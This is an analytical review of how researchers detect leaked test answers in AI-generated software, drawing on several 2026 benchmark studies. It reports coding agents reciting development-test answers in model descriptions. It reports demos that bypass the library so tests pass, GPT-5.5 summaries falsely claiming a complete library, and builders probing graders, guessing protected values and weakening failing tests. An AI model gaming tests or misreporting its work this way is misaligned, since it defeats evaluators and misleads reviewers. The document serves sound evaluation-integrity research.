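Studies of real inspections suggest some caution about using only two inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared the available models on data from actual inspections and found that, with fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and they substantially underestimated the number of defects. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* studied naturally occurring defects in requirements documents from a student project. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but still useful for deciding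 whether to inspect again. Both studies counted ordinary defects, and leaked answers might be easier or harder to spot.

With such small numbers, it also helps to give a range. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend intervals over single estimates because they carry more information. In the example with 8, 6 and 4, a rough 95% interval runs from the 10 leaks already found to about 15, so the readers might have found every leak or missed about a third of them.

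A more basic problem for Build-and-Find is that the two-reader method needs some leaks to work with. If a second person read the 47 builds and also found nothing, that would be reassuring, but the formula would give zero divided by zero, not a detection rate.

Planted leaks don't have this problem, and Lin has released the artifacts and the question banks, so an outside group could run the test without building anything. Ideally, two readers would look for the same planted leaks, because the group would know about every leak that both missed. Suppose each reader finds 17 of 20. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss $0.15^2\times 20$ leaks, or less than one. If they both missed the same three, the second reader would have added nothing, and the auditors could learn from those three leaks what kind of material their inspection can't detect.

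## When have answers been found written into generated software?

Lin found no leaked answers in the 47 builds of Build-and-Find. Singh and colleagues did find some in *Agentic-imodels*, where the builders could read part of the test and could try dozens of times to raise their score.

The artifact in that experiment is a Python file that defines a regression model, which is a program that learns from a table of data how to predict a number. The finder, GPT-4o, receives only the description that the regression model prints, not the code or the data.

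The builders had to make the model both accurate and easy to describe, but these goals conflict. Of the existing models compared, a neural network called TabPFN predicted best, but GPT-4o passed only 17% of the held-out tests when it read TabPFN's description. It passed 69% with ordinary linear regression, which ranked far lower for accuracy. Builders could avoid this conflict by keeping a complicated model and printing the test answers next to it.

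The instruction told the builders not to write in the answers "without actually building a model", so a builder that wrote in the answers and also built a model could claim to have obeyed.

Singh and colleagues did nine runs with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Six runs tested each agent at three levels of reasoning effort, and the other three repeated one Claude setting with small changes to the prompt. The nine runs produced 467 working models.

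### How a gap in the scores led to the text

For four of the nine runs, the researchers plotted each model's score on the 43 development tests, which the builders could see, against its score on the 157 held-out tests. Some models did much better on the development tests than on the held-out ones, most noticeably in the run with Codex at its highest effort. The researchers then read these models' descriptions, which often contained answers to the development tests.

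The comparison works because an answer written into a model's description helps with only one question. Suppose a model computes y = 3·x0 + 2·x1, and its description includes the line "Prediction at x0 = 2, x1 = 0: 6". GPT-4o can copy the 6 if a development test asks about that point. But if a held-out test asks about x0 = 1.7 and x1 = −0.4, GPT-4o has to use the equation in the description to calculate 4.3, and it will probably fail if the description has no usable equation.

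This also means that the comparison can miss a builder that recites answers next to a clear description. These figures are invented:

| Description | Development tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear equation | 33 of 43 (77%) | 110 of 157 (70%) | 7 points |
| Clear equation and 3 recited answers | 36 of 43 (84%) | 110 of 157 (70%) | 14 points |
| Confusing table and 20 recited answers | 38 of 43 (88%) | 63 of 157 (40%) | 48 points |

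The third model's score stands out, but the second's might not. If we treat the 43 tests as a random sample of possible questions, luck can move a score of about 77% by 12 or 13 points either way. Three recited answers add only seven points, so an auditor would have to read the description to find them.

A builder might also produce a gap without writing in any answers, by adjusting the layout of its description to suit the questions it can see. The two sets of tests also differ in content. Singh and colleagues describe the split as random, but 17 of the 43 development tests require a prediction at a given point and only two require identifying which input would produce a given output. The held-out set has 26 tests of each kind.

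Some differences between similar tests are too large to be explained by a few models reciting answers. Across all the models, including the existing ones, 87% of attempts passed the development test that asks which inputs hardly matter, but 7% passed the held-out tests that ask for the one input with no effect. On tests about a quadratic function, the pass rate rose from 59% on the development set to 92% on the held-out set. A model that recites no answers could therefore easily score differently on the two sets, so a large gap is a reason to read the text rather than proof of cheating.

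### How many models recited answers?

The paper doesn't give the number of models with a suspiciously large gap, or say how many of those had recited answers when the researchers read their descriptions. The only indication of frequency is the word "often", which can't be turned into a rate for the 467 models, especially since the plot covers only four runs.

Singh and colleagues report that, with the suspicious models excluded, development and held-out scores had a correlation of r = 0.65 across the remaining 228 points. A model's development score therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in held-out scores (0.65² ≈ 0.42). The researchers take this as evidence that most of the models' descriptions also work for new questions.

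It's weaker evidence that the remaining models are free of recited answers. Removing the models with the largest gaps will usually raise the correlation, whether or not the others recited answers. The correlation would also stay the same if every model had gained the same number of points by reciting answers, because adding a constant to one set of scores doesn't affect it.

The recited answers can't have inflated the paper's main comparison between models, because its scores for ease of description come from the held-out tests. The researchers also checked whether the results depended on GPT-4o by grading models from one run with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. This suggests that the choice of grader made little difference, but it wouldn't expose a recited answer, because all three graders can copy a number from a page. The researchers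 had to change the questions to expose recited answers.

### Descriptions that leave out part of the model

A model can have good held-out scores even if its description is inaccurate. HingeEBM, one of the highlighted models, predicts in two stages. The first fits a fairly simple model made of straight-line segments. If that leaves enough unexplained, a second, more complicated model corrects the errors. The printed description covers only the first stage, and simplifies that to a single straight-line equation.

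In the paper's example, the researchers generated data in which the input x2 has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. The description gives a single slope of 1.54. At x2 = −2, with the other inputs at zero, the true rule gives −0.6 and the printed equation gives about −3.2. The second stage is meant to correct such errors, but a reader of the description wouldn't know that stage exists. The description also calls the model "Ridge Regression", but the code uses a different method.

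HingeEBM still passed 71% of the held-out tests, slightly better than ordinary linear regression, and its predictions were nearly as good as TabPFN's. Singh and colleagues treat separating the display from the predictor as a design technique. In eight of the ten models they highlight, the display is optimised separately from the model, although not all of these displays leave out part of the predictor.

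A simplified description can be reasonable, since a reader may prefer an approximate equation to an exact one that nobody can follow, but it should be labeled as approximate. An auditor could check such a description without a question bank by running the model on random inputs and comparing its predictions with those of the printed equation.

### Why did these builders recite answers when Lin's did not?

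The two experiments gave their builders very different opportunities:

| | Agentic-imodels | Build-and-Find |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Builder could read 43 of 200 | Hidden from the builder |
| Feedback from the test | After each change | None |
| Attempts | 42 to 103 working models per run | One build per trial |
| Answers in the artifact | Some models recited them | Lin found none |

A builder in Agentic-imodels could see which question it was failing, and it had many chances to raise its score by adding the answer to the description. Even if a builder had only a 2% chance of trying this in any one round, it would try it at least once in 50 rounds about 64% of the time. Once the score had risen, the builder would have a reason to keep the answer there.

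Lin's builders had no such opportunity, so the results don't conflict. Lin's clean inspection shows little about what the same models would do if they could see the questions and had a score to improve.

The comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the questions from the effect of repeated feedback, because Agentic-imodels had both and Build-and-Find had neither. The builders and tasks also differed. A useful experiment would give some builders the questions but only one attempt, and give others many attempts but show them only their scores.

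### Passing the tests without the library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) tried something close to the second of these arrangements. Their builders could run the tests any number of times but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

The builders were two versions of GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers asked them to rebuild an interactive table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, as a reusable library for the web framework Angular. The original table is for React, another web framework. The builders had its source code, so they could look up how any part of the table should behave.

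A set of 222 tests checks the result by operating the table in a browser. A library can't appear in a browser by itself, so the tests run on a demo, a small application that should call the library to display the table.

Each builder worked three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, it had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them but was told to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, that warning and some of the other guidance were removed. The request for a reusable library was the same in every run.

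Without access to the tests, the builders produced software that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the builders used the tests, and their software passed 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for four functions of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns, and moving around with the keyboard. In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the demo bypassed the library and used its own code for at least one of these functions. This happened in 20 of the 48 combinations of run and function. In 12 of the 20, the library contained a working version that the demo never called, and in the other eight it had no working version. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and passed 221 tests.

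The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library and running the tests again. When they disabled column resizing in one of the GPT-5.5 runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change in a Claude run whose demo used its library made 12 of the 29 fail. Disabling the library's version made no difference for any of the 12 functions that the GPT-5.5 demo had bypassed.

The problem was more common with GPT-5.5, which bypassed or omitted library functions in five of its six runs with access to the tests. Claude did so in two of six, both without the warning. None of the six runs without access had the problem, but the comparison is limited because Ma and colleagues wrote the demos for those runs themselves and connected them to the libraries. The builders therefore had no chance to put the code in the demo instead. Eighteen runs on one task are also too few to show how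 common the problem is elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the builders had no answers to copy and the tests checked real behaviour. It isn't direct leakage either. Searching for the test names wouldn't have helped, because the tests require demo pages with particular identifiers, which a legitimate demo also has to include. In one run, for example, Claude planned to make its demo pages match the test names exactly, but its demo used the library for all four functions.

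But unused code could mislead a finder. Suppose a question is about how the software sorts rows. A finder that opens the library's sorting code could describe it accurately and choose the gold option, even though the running program never calls that code. The unused code would have the same effect as a false README, and might be more convincing because finders tend to trust source files.

The builders' own summaries would also have misled a reviewer. At the end of one run, GPT-5.5 listed services for selection, sorting and column sizing among the things it had built. The files existed, but no page of the demo imported them. In another run, it said the library was complete, although it had left out selection, sorting and resizing. To check claims like these, a reviewer has to follow the calls from the running program, because a function with the right name may do nothing.

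### Looking for the hidden test

Builders sometimes look for the test even when they are given neither the questions nor a score. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build customer-service agents from a business's records, such as handbooks, email threads and call transcripts. The finished agents are scored on how well they serve simulated customers in conversations that the builder never sees. Each builder has up to eight hours and no internet access, and it has to write its own tests if it wants feedback before submitting.

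The researchers examined the transcripts and flagged attempts to get at the evaluation in 17% of runs with OpenCode and 21% with Kimi Code, both running the model Kimi K3, and in 42% of runs with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. Each combination of coding tool and model built one agent for each of 53 tasks, so these percentages correspond to about 9, 11 and 22 runs.

Some builders searched their working environment for held-out data. Others read the grader's source code or tried to find protected values by testing guesses. Still others looked for hidden material, such as the guidelines for the simulated customers. None succeeded, because Shi and colleagues had kept all the correct answers out of the environment.

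The percentages count any run with at least one flagged attempt, so they combine behaviour of varying seriousness. Guessing protected values one by one is hard to explain innocently. Opening a file of guidelines could be ordinary curiosity, especially in a task where the builder must piece together its instructions from whatever records it finds. Shi and colleagues call these attempts "cheating-adjacent", which seems a fair description.

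The figures don't measure the rate for Build-and-Find, where builders start with a complete specification and so have less reason to search. If one of the flagged attempts had succeeded, the builder could have copied the protected values into the software, where they would have looked like ordinary business rules.

Submitted software can also look up stored answers during grading if the grader runs it where it can access them. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, using agents they had instructed to attack the benchmark.

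Shi and colleagues also found builders gaming tests they had written themselves. In six runs, all with Kimi Code, the builder weakened a failing test instead of fixing the software. In another case, a builder couldn't find a slide deck that the company's records mentioned, so it invented the missing rule, wrote a test for it, and adjusted the software until the test passed. This couldn't improve the final score, because the real evaluation used the company's actual rules. But the code matched the test, so a reader would have needed the company's own documents to discover that the rule was made up.

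## How is a search for leaked answers carried out?

A search for leaked answers usually combines a script with a human reader. The script lists every passage in the artifact that resembles the test, and the reader decides which passages are leaks. Lin inspected the Build-and-Find artifacts by hand, but other researchers have published scripted searches of agents' working files, bug reports and generated literature surveys. Similar methods would work on software.

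The auditor decides which files to check, derives search strings from the question bank and answer key, and searches the files for them. A person then reads each match in context and records a decision using a rule written in advance.

### Settling which files count

Lin inspected nearly everything the finder could open. The finder's copy has no version history, so an answer in an old commit couldn't have raised a score, but it would still show that the builder had seen the test. Searching more files with a script takes almost no extra time, so it makes sense to search the builder's whole directory and note for each match whether the finder could have read it.

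File names can also reveal information. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had language models interview a customer, played by another model, and then build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. They kept one log file out of the builders' reach because its name, `events-usersim.jsonl`, would have revealed that the customer was simulated.

The auditor also has to record which version of the files a finding applies to. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmark set-ups and confirmed that test material had got into prompts, examples or other inputs in four of them. Three had the problem in their current version, but USACO, a set of programming problems, had it only in an older one.

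### Turning the test into search strings

For each Build-and-Find task, the question bank supplies 15 identifiers, 15 question texts and 60 option texts. The answer key adds the letters of the correct answers, and the specification adds requirement numbers such as SR4.

Identifiers are the easiest to find because they have only one spelling. A search for "q_nw_" followed by two digits would find every question identifier in the same form as the middleware question's. Srivastava and colleagues relied on this when they checked whether generated agents could read attachments. An attachment's contents arrive in a field called `file_data`, so an agent whose code never mentioned that name couldn't be reading them. One such agent looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64" instead.

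Very short strings produce false matches. The letter B occurs all over any program, so a script has to look for it next to a question identifier or in a run of answers such as "B, D, A". When Yang and colleagues checked whether bug reports gave away the code that fixed the bug, they counted a copied line only if it had at least five tokens (words, names or symbols) and 20 characters other than spaces. Without such a limit, a line like `return None` would match in many places.

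The search should include the wrong options as well as the correct ones, because a builder is unlikely to have found the wording of the wrong options in its specification.

### Exact matching and five-word overlap

An exact search finds a string only if the artifact contains the same characters in the same order. Scripts usually ignore differences in capitalization, punctuation and line breaks, but they still miss the string if a single word has changed.

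To find near matches, a script can break two texts into overlapping five-word sequences and measure how many they share. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in both texts together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It is 1 if the two texts have exactly the same sequences and 0 if they share none.

Take the phrase "registration order drives outer-to-inner call order" from the gold option of the middleware question. If the script splits hyphenated words, the phrase has eight words and four sequences:

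```text
registration order drives outer to
order drives outer to inner
drives outer to inner call
outer to inner call order
```

If the script treats "outer-to-inner" as one word, the phrase has only six words and two sequences. This choice can decide whether the script notices a copy, as these invented README sentences show:

| README sentence | Similarity with hyphenated words kept whole | Similarity with hyphenated words split |
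|---|---|---|
| "Registration order drives outer-to-inner call order." | 2/2 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| "Registration order drives outer to inner call order." | 0/6 = 0 | 4/4 = 1 |
| "Registration order always drives outer-to-inner call order." | 0/5 = 0 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| "Middleware runs in the order in which it was registered, outermost first." | 0/10 = 0 | 0/12 = 0 |

Leaving out two hyphens lowers the similarity score from 1 to 0 unless the script splits hyphenated words. Inserting "always" breaks two of the four original sequences and creates three new ones, so the score drops to 0.29 even with splitting. Such edits lower the score less for long passages. A copied 40-word passage would still score about 0.78 with one word inserted in the middle.

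The last sentence in the table reveals the answer as plainly as the others but scores zero either way. Five-word overlap measures copying, so it misses a paraphrase that shares no five consecutive words with the original.

The score also depends on how much text the script compares at once. A README of 2,000 words has up to 1,996 sequences, so even if it contains the whole phrase, the similarity can be as low as 4/1,996, or 0.002. The script can avoid this by comparing one sentence at a time, or by dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the option. The second method gives 4/4 however long the README is. Yang and colleagues used a measure of this kind, with four-word sequences, as a secondary check when comparing generated code with the accepted fix.

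Sequences can also help distinguish text copied from the test from text copied from the specification. Lin's specification has the clause "the concrete registration order is preserved and drives the outer-to-inner call order". With hyphenated words split, this clause shares only the sequence "outer to inner call order" with the phrase from the gold option. The other three sequences appear in the option but not in the clause, so a README that contains them is closer to the test than to the clause. This is still only a lead, because a builder could easily arrive at the same words by shortening the clause.

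Yang and colleagues measured how much exact matching misses in a small test on a related problem. They gave two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a bug report and the path of a file to change, and asked for the key code change. A script then searched the outputs for any distinctive line from the accepted fix, ignoring differences in spacing. Two of the researchers read a sample of the outputs and agreed that five reproduced something specific to the accepted fix. The script had found one of those five, and had flagged two outputs that the readers judged not to be reproductions. Five cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, but Yang and colleagues decided that they couldn't base conclusions on the script.

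### Why a person has to read the matches

Each task must pass a leak check before any scored run of AppSci-Bench. A script searches everything the builder could see during a trial run, including its files, the record of its model calls and the event log. It looks for signs of privileged files, pointers to the evaluation and leaked context. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately tuned it to flag too much. It produced 348 matches across seven tasks, and a person read each one in context and found no real leaks.

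One phrase the search flagged was "ground truth", a common name for the correct answers in a test. The builders had used it for the answers to test cases they wrote themselves. A list of forbidden words can't distinguish this use from a leak, because only the surrounding text shows whose answers the phrase refers to.

Reading the script's 348 false alarms at two minutes each would take less than 12 hours, which is reasonable for a search that errs on the side of caution. The bigger worry is that a reader may stop paying close attention after 300 false alarms in a row. The search found no leaks, but that doesn't show how well the script finds them, since there may have been none to find.

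A narrower search can find real cases. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 AI systems to write literature surveys on 100 topics and scored the results partly on how closely they resembled a human-written survey on the same topic. A system that found the human survey online could copy it. The researchers therefore searched all 1,062 generated surveys for the title of the matching human one, including versions that differed only in capitals, punctuation or version numbers. They then read every flagged survey and counted a leak only if a substantial part of the content was based on the human survey, so a passing citation didn't count.

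They confirmed 141 leaks, spread very unevenly:

| Type of system | Confirmed leaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language models on their own | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| Specialised survey-writing systems | 46 of 665 | 6.9% |
| Deep-research agents, which search the web | 93 of 197 | 47.2% |

The deep-research figure combines two products with very different rates, 8.2% for Qwen's and 85.9% for Gemini's.

A paper's title is an unusually good search string because it is long and distinctive, and anyone who cites the paper has to reproduce it. A leaked test answer in a README has no title to search for. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a system that paraphrased the human survey without citing its title. A text search for leaked answers would likewise miss a builder that paraphrases a gold option.

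They also recalculated the scores without the leaked surveys. The deep-research agents' main similarity score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14, but this is weak evidence that the leaks mattered little, because removing those surveys changed the mix of agents. Qwen's agent produced about half of the surveys before the removal and 90 of the 104 that remained. An auditor who drops flagged artifacts should check which systems produced the remaining ones.

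In generated software, the reader has to check the code as well as the matching sentence. According to Lin's corrected labels, the builders implemented between 35.0% and 83.3% of the specified features, so a README sentence that repeats the specification may well describe a feature the code doesn't have.

### Finding out how many matches are normal

Even genuine matches can mislead if nobody knows how often they occur in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues examined 199 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which gives a model a bug report from a real project. They wanted to test whether models could identify the files the accepted fix changed, which is too easy if the report names one of them. They found that 63 of the 199 reports (31.7%) named such a file.

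The figure looks less bad for the benchmark when set beside the comparison group. For each task, the researchers had chosen a similar bug fix from the same project that wasn't part of SWE-bench, matched on date, report length, size of the change and other factors. Of these 199 reports, 57 (28.6%) named a changed file. With samples of this size, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. People who report bugs often name the file they think is at fault, whether or not the report ends up in a benchmark. Both percentages are lower bounds, since the search only found exact names.

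The comparison shows that the benchmark's reports are ordinary, but a report that names the file still reveals the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped every pair in which either report named the file, which removed 98 of the 199 pairs. The benchmark reports they kept averaged 172 words, while those they dropped averaged 328. The share of pairs removed ranged from 27% for the Sphinx project to 76% for scikit-learn. Likewise, a rule that discarded every piece of generated software with a matching phrase would probably remove mostly the best-documented ones.

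Build-and-Find needs a different comparison group, which could be the parts of the specification that no question covers. Suppose the READMEs repeat 30% of the distinctive phrases behind the questions and 28% of the phrases that no question uses. The builders are then probably just copying their instructions. If the second figure were 5%, the builders would seem to have known what the questions would cover. But the questions may cover the most important features, which any README would mention more often, so the auditor should choose comparison phrases of similar importance.

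An auditor can also test the search by running it with text from a different task. Yang and colleagues compared the generated code with lines from other fixes in the same project and found no matches, so their script at least wasn't flagging code just for sharing the project's general style. An auditor of Build-and-Find could search the database artifacts for phrases from the web-framework questions. Any matches would have to be coincidences or common programming terms, although a database and a web framework would probably share fewer phrases by chance than two web frameworks would.

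### Deciding what may stay

Two members of Yang's team independently made 117 judgments about the nine benchmark set-ups and agreed on 90 (77%). They agreed on whether a leak had happened, and by what route, for only four of the nine set-ups. They then settled their differences by consulting their definitions and the evidence. Their rules also included an "unknown" category, so that a missing log didn't count as evidence that nothing had leaked.

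*SKILLREVISE* (2026) has a more detailed rule for what may stay in a text. It concerns skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent can load before starting a task. A model revises the skill after seeing where an agent failed, and could improve the next result by writing the task's answer into the instructions. The checklist distinguishes five kinds of leak:

| Kind of leak | What has to go | What may stay |
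|---|---|---|
| Task answers | Final answers, exact code changes, copied solution steps | Format checks and a general order of work |
| Details of one task | Fixed paths, file names, identifiers and constants | Instructions to look these up while working |
| Grader leakage | Hidden tests, expected outputs, guessed thresholds | Checks based on requirements the agent could see |
| Overfitted repairs | A procedure that fits only the task just seen | A rule that also works with different files and values |
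| Leaks in general advice | Facts or answers carried over from a task | Short advice with conditions for when it applies |

The researchers read a sample of the final skills and advice from four benchmarks and found no direct answer leakage. They don't give the sample size, so readers can't calculate a bound on the leak rate. They acknowledge that this check can't rule out leaks in discarded drafts and that a model can still tailor a skill to the checks it sees failing. Their records suggest that such tailoring is a real risk, listing over-specific or hard-coded repairs as the main failure in 2 of 122 revisions on one benchmark and as a secondary failure in 10.

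*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents, applies a similar rule before accepting a skill. An automated check rejects skills that contain file names, paths or unexplained constants specific to the task, commands copied from the reference solution, or expected outputs. Submissions that pass this and three other automated checks then get at least 30 minutes of human review. The benchmark also requires people to write their skills independently of the tasks, which removes much of the opportunity for leaks.

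They also filter out tasks on which skills make no measurable difference, because such tasks carry little information. This filter is unlikely to catch a leak that the leak check missed, because a skill that contained the answer would make a very large difference.

Both rules would need changes to work on generated software. A skill should be useful for many tasks, so a fixed path or constant in it is suspicious. But a finished program needs its own file names and port numbers, and its tests need expected outputs. An auditor applying the SkillsBench rule to Build-and-Find artifacts would have to reject nearly all of them.

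A rule for software could instead depend on where the text might have come from. Question identifiers, answer keys and the text of wrong options should count as leaks unless the reader can find another source for them. Wording from the specification may stay if it describes the code accurately; otherwise it counts as a documentation error. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, builders wrote descriptions of statistical models. The rule would allow a description to include the model's equation, but not a prediction for exactly the inputs in a test question.

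### Scripts, people and models compared

A script can search all 47 of Lin's artifacts in seconds and repeat the search whenever the search strings change. Its errors depend on how strict the search is. The loose search in AppSci-Bench gave 348 false alarms. The strict one that Yang and colleagues tried missed four of the five cases that people had recognised, and two of its three matches were wrong.

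A person can recognise a paraphrase and tell whose "ground truth" a comment refers to, but reading all of Lin's artifacts would take about 55 hours, even at one second per line. Reviewing the 87 tasks in SkillsBench for half an hour each would take 43.5 hours, not counting the submissions that reviewers rejected. People also miss some leaks, and auditors can estimate how often by planting known ones.

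Having a language model read the same artifacts would take perhaps two million tokens, assuming about ten per line. That is less than 1% of the tokens the builders used to write them. A model can also match ideas expressed in different words, which a word-overlap check can't do.

It is much less clear how accurate a model would be. Lin's model grader mostly agreed with the human one, but grading a short answer is easier than finding one suspicious sentence in a repository. Guo and colleagues had two models judge surveys from the same four systems. The two models' rankings were very similar for outlines (a correlation of 0.88) but much less so for content (0.34), which suggests that an auditor's results on long texts could depend on the choice of model. Moon and colleagues found that comments can sway model judges, so a claim in a README that there is no test material might influence a model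 searching for it.

The auditor can easily filter out false alarms based on invented text by requiring the model to quote each passage it flags and having a script confirm that the passage exists. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this with a judge in *OPD Before RL*. A person still has to decide whether a real passage is a leak.

It would be sensible to use a script to search for identifiers, keys and long phrases, a model to look for paraphrases in the documentation and comments, and a person to review everything either of them flags. The person should also read some of the material that neither flagged, because otherwise they can't find leaks that both missed.

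Yang and colleagues estimated how much reproduced code their detection script caught by reading a sample of each model's outputs. They read every output that the script had flagged, every one that a looser script had flagged, the 15 others with the most overlapping words, and 20 chosen at random from the remaining 60 or so. For GPT-4.1, the script had flagged one of the three reproductions they found, an unweighted detection rate of 33%. Each randomly chosen output represented about three of the remaining outputs, including itself, and weighting the sample to account for this lowered the estimate to 19%.

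## Which leaks does reading the finished software miss?

An audit of the software checks only one of the ways an answer can reach the finder. Answers can also come from the finder's prompt, its training, or other files on the same computer if it can open them. A leak through any of these can make the score wrong even when the software contains no leaked answers.

An auditor therefore has to look in several places, especially the transcript, which is the log of what an agent read, ran and wrote during a run:

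| How the answer reached the finder | Where an auditor could see it |
|---|---|
| The builder copied it into the software | The software |
| The builder read the questions and put the answers in its own words | The builder's transcript |
| The finder opened a file outside its directory | The finder's transcript |
| The benchmark's own code put it in the prompt | The prompt, exactly as sent |
| The finder learned it in training | None of these |

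### Finders that looked outside their directories

To measure how much the finders could guess, Lin gave them the questions but no software in 72 runs. The transcripts show that 11 of these finders read files outside their directories. Three read files that contained answers: the specification, a question file with the gold answers marked, or another finder's answer file. Six read starter projects for other tasks, and two read copies of software from other runs.

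Removing the 11 runs raised accuracy from 94.5% to 97.2%. This is odd, because finders that had seen answers should have done better than the rest. The published percentages imply that the three finders with access to answers got only 21 of 45 questions right, while the other eight got 111 of 120.

Lin gives no reason for this. Shuffling the options might be part of it, since the marked question file lists the correct letters for the options' original order. A finder that copied those letters would get about a quarter of the questions right. But leaving many questions unanswered would also lower the total.

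Whatever the cause, the 11 runs change the study's apparent result. Finders with access to the software scored 96.7%, which is about two points above the uncorrected control but not measurably different from the corrected one. Lin had also used the control to pick ten questions that finders couldn't answer reliably without the software, and four of them no longer qualify once the 11 runs are removed.

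In 62 of the 1,476 runs in the main analysis (4%), the finder reached outside its directory, counting file listings and git commands as well as reads. The rate in the control was 15%, even though Lin counted only reads there. A finder with no software to inspect may have more reason to look outside its directory.

None of the finders in the main analysis read the specification or the marked question file, but one finder's search of the parent directory returned other finders' answer files. Some of these could have worked as an answer key, because finders on the same trial normally see the options in the same shuffled order.

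Excluding the 62 runs changes accuracy by at most 0.11 points, but this is weak evidence against cheating. Overall accuracy is so high that even if all 62 finders had cheated and scored 100%, removing them would lower it by only about 0.14 points. Excluding the runs also leaves every builder's rank for inspection effort unchanged, which is better evidence because a finder that already has the answers can stop reading early.

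The free-text test had a similar weakness. The grading rubric was two directory levels above each finder's working folder. The finders probably didn't open it, because they got only 13 of 48 answers right without the software.

A finder can read the wrong file without meaning to cheat. For example, a search that starts one directory too high will return other finders' answers. CAISI's *Background* to its work on evaluation cheating counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or meant. This makes sense for an audit, because the score is equally unreliable whether or not the model meant to cheat.

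### Did any builder see the questions?

Lin's paper reports no check of the builders' transcripts. This gap is significant because the builders worked in the benchmark's own repository without a sandbox. The same 12 configurations served as builders and finders, so some models that looked outside their directories as finders may also have done so as builders.

If builders did this as often as finders in the main analysis, about two of the 48 builds would be affected, or about seven at the control's rate. Neither rate necessarily applies to builders, because they start with a complete specification and have plenty to do. But Shi and colleagues flagged attempts to reach held-out material in 17% to 42% of builders' runs in *τ^τ-Bench*, so the possibility is worth checking.

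A script could, with little effort, search 48 transcripts for the name of the question file, question identifiers and the text of the wrong options. Any match in something the builder read would show that it had seen at least part of the test. A reviewer could then reread that builder's README, looking more closely at sentences that had seemed harmless.

A clean result would also be useful, because reading the software can't rule out that a builder saw the questions and paraphrased the answers. If complete transcripts show that no builder opened the question file, a sentence that resembles a gold option most likely came from the specification. This is better evidence than another reading of 200,000 lines of code, at least for leaks that begin with a builder finding the test.

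### Answers that the evaluators gave away

Sometimes the benchmark itself sends the agent the answer. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe two such leaks in their own benchmark. (This is Meng-Hsuan Lin, not the author of Build-and-Find.) Their agents extract values, such as a sensor's supply voltage, from the datasheets of electronic components. The score depends on whether the extracted value matches the datasheet.

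Late in development, a code review found that the program that wrote the prompts was copying each question's whole record into the agent's message. The record included the correct value, the page and sentence it came from, the strings the answer had to contain, and the grader's error tolerance. The second leak was in the free-text descriptions of the questions. Their writers had often paraphrased the answer, so most descriptions gave away the number.

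Ye and Lin fixed the leak by listing the fields an agent may see and withholding everything else. This is safer than listing forbidden fields, because a field added later stays hidden by default. They also rewrote the descriptions, added 12 automatic tests to keep the leak from returning, and reran the whole experiment.

Ye and Lin point out that a new run doesn't fix a threshold that was chosen because leaky runs passed it. They had chosen their questions and the strings required in each answer while the prompt was still leaking, so they asked a second person, who hadn't seen the original strings, to derive the strings again from the datasheets. The two versions agreed on 21 of 25 questions and differed on two, and the second person left two unanswered.

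Even this check leaked an answer, because its instructions used "1.7" as an example of how to write a number, and 1.7 was the answer to one of the questions. An earlier draft had given away four answers, which Ye and Lin fixed before the check began, but they noticed the 1.7 leak only while preparing their files for release. It probably did little harm, because the reader wrote "min 1.7" even though the example said to write "1.7" instead.

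Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, found two leaks because a result looked wrong. They tested how well agents recover when a recipe-conversion service rejects their request. One group of agents got a plain-English explanation of the error, and another got the same explanation plus a structured suggestion that contained the fix. In an early version of the experiment, the two groups did about equally well, although the second had much more help.

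The plain-English messages also contained the fix, such as the brand of flour the service would accept. Canedo and Chethan removed these details, but the gap between the groups still didn't widen as expected. A further search revealed the second leak. For each task, the program was sending the agents a note, written for the experimenters, that described what success looked like. One note read "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". The notes gave the answers to every group, including one that was supposed to get only a generic error message.

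After the repairs, the agents with structured suggestions did much better on two of the three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 96.7% of attempts with the suggestions and 60.0% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 86.7% with them and 46.7% without. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 63.3% with them and 50.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance with 30 attempts in each group.

These leaks were found because they hid the effect the experiment was meant to show. If they had exaggerated it, they might have gone unnoticed. An evaluator can't rely on surprising results to reveal a leak, so Canedo and Chethan wrote a script to run before each experiment. It takes the correct values from the code that checks the answers, adds some likely paraphrases, searches every task field that the model will see, and reports a failure if it finds a match.

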